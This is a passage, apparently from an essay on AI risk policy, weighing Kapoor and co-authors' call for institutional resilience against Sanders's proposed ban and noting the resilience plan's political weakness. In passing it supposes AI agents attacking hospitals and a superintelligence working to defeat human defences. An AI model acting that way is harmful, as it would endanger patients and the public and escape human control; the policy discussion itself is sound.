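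They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For example, a hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an AI agent. A senator who finds talk of extinction absurd can still vote to fund such measures. The charge of regulatory capture doesn't apply to them, because a hospital's backup system doesn't keep start-ups out of the market.

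Resilience would be much less use against a superintelligence that was trying to defeat it. Kapoor and his co-authors can reply that nobody has shown such a system to be near, but their plan depends on that judgment as much as Sanders's ban depends on the opposite one. Their plan is also politically weak, because legislators tend to put off spending on backups until something has gone wrong. Coxon, by contrast, had dozens of members of Congress calling for action within days, though Sanders's ban had still not passed three months later.
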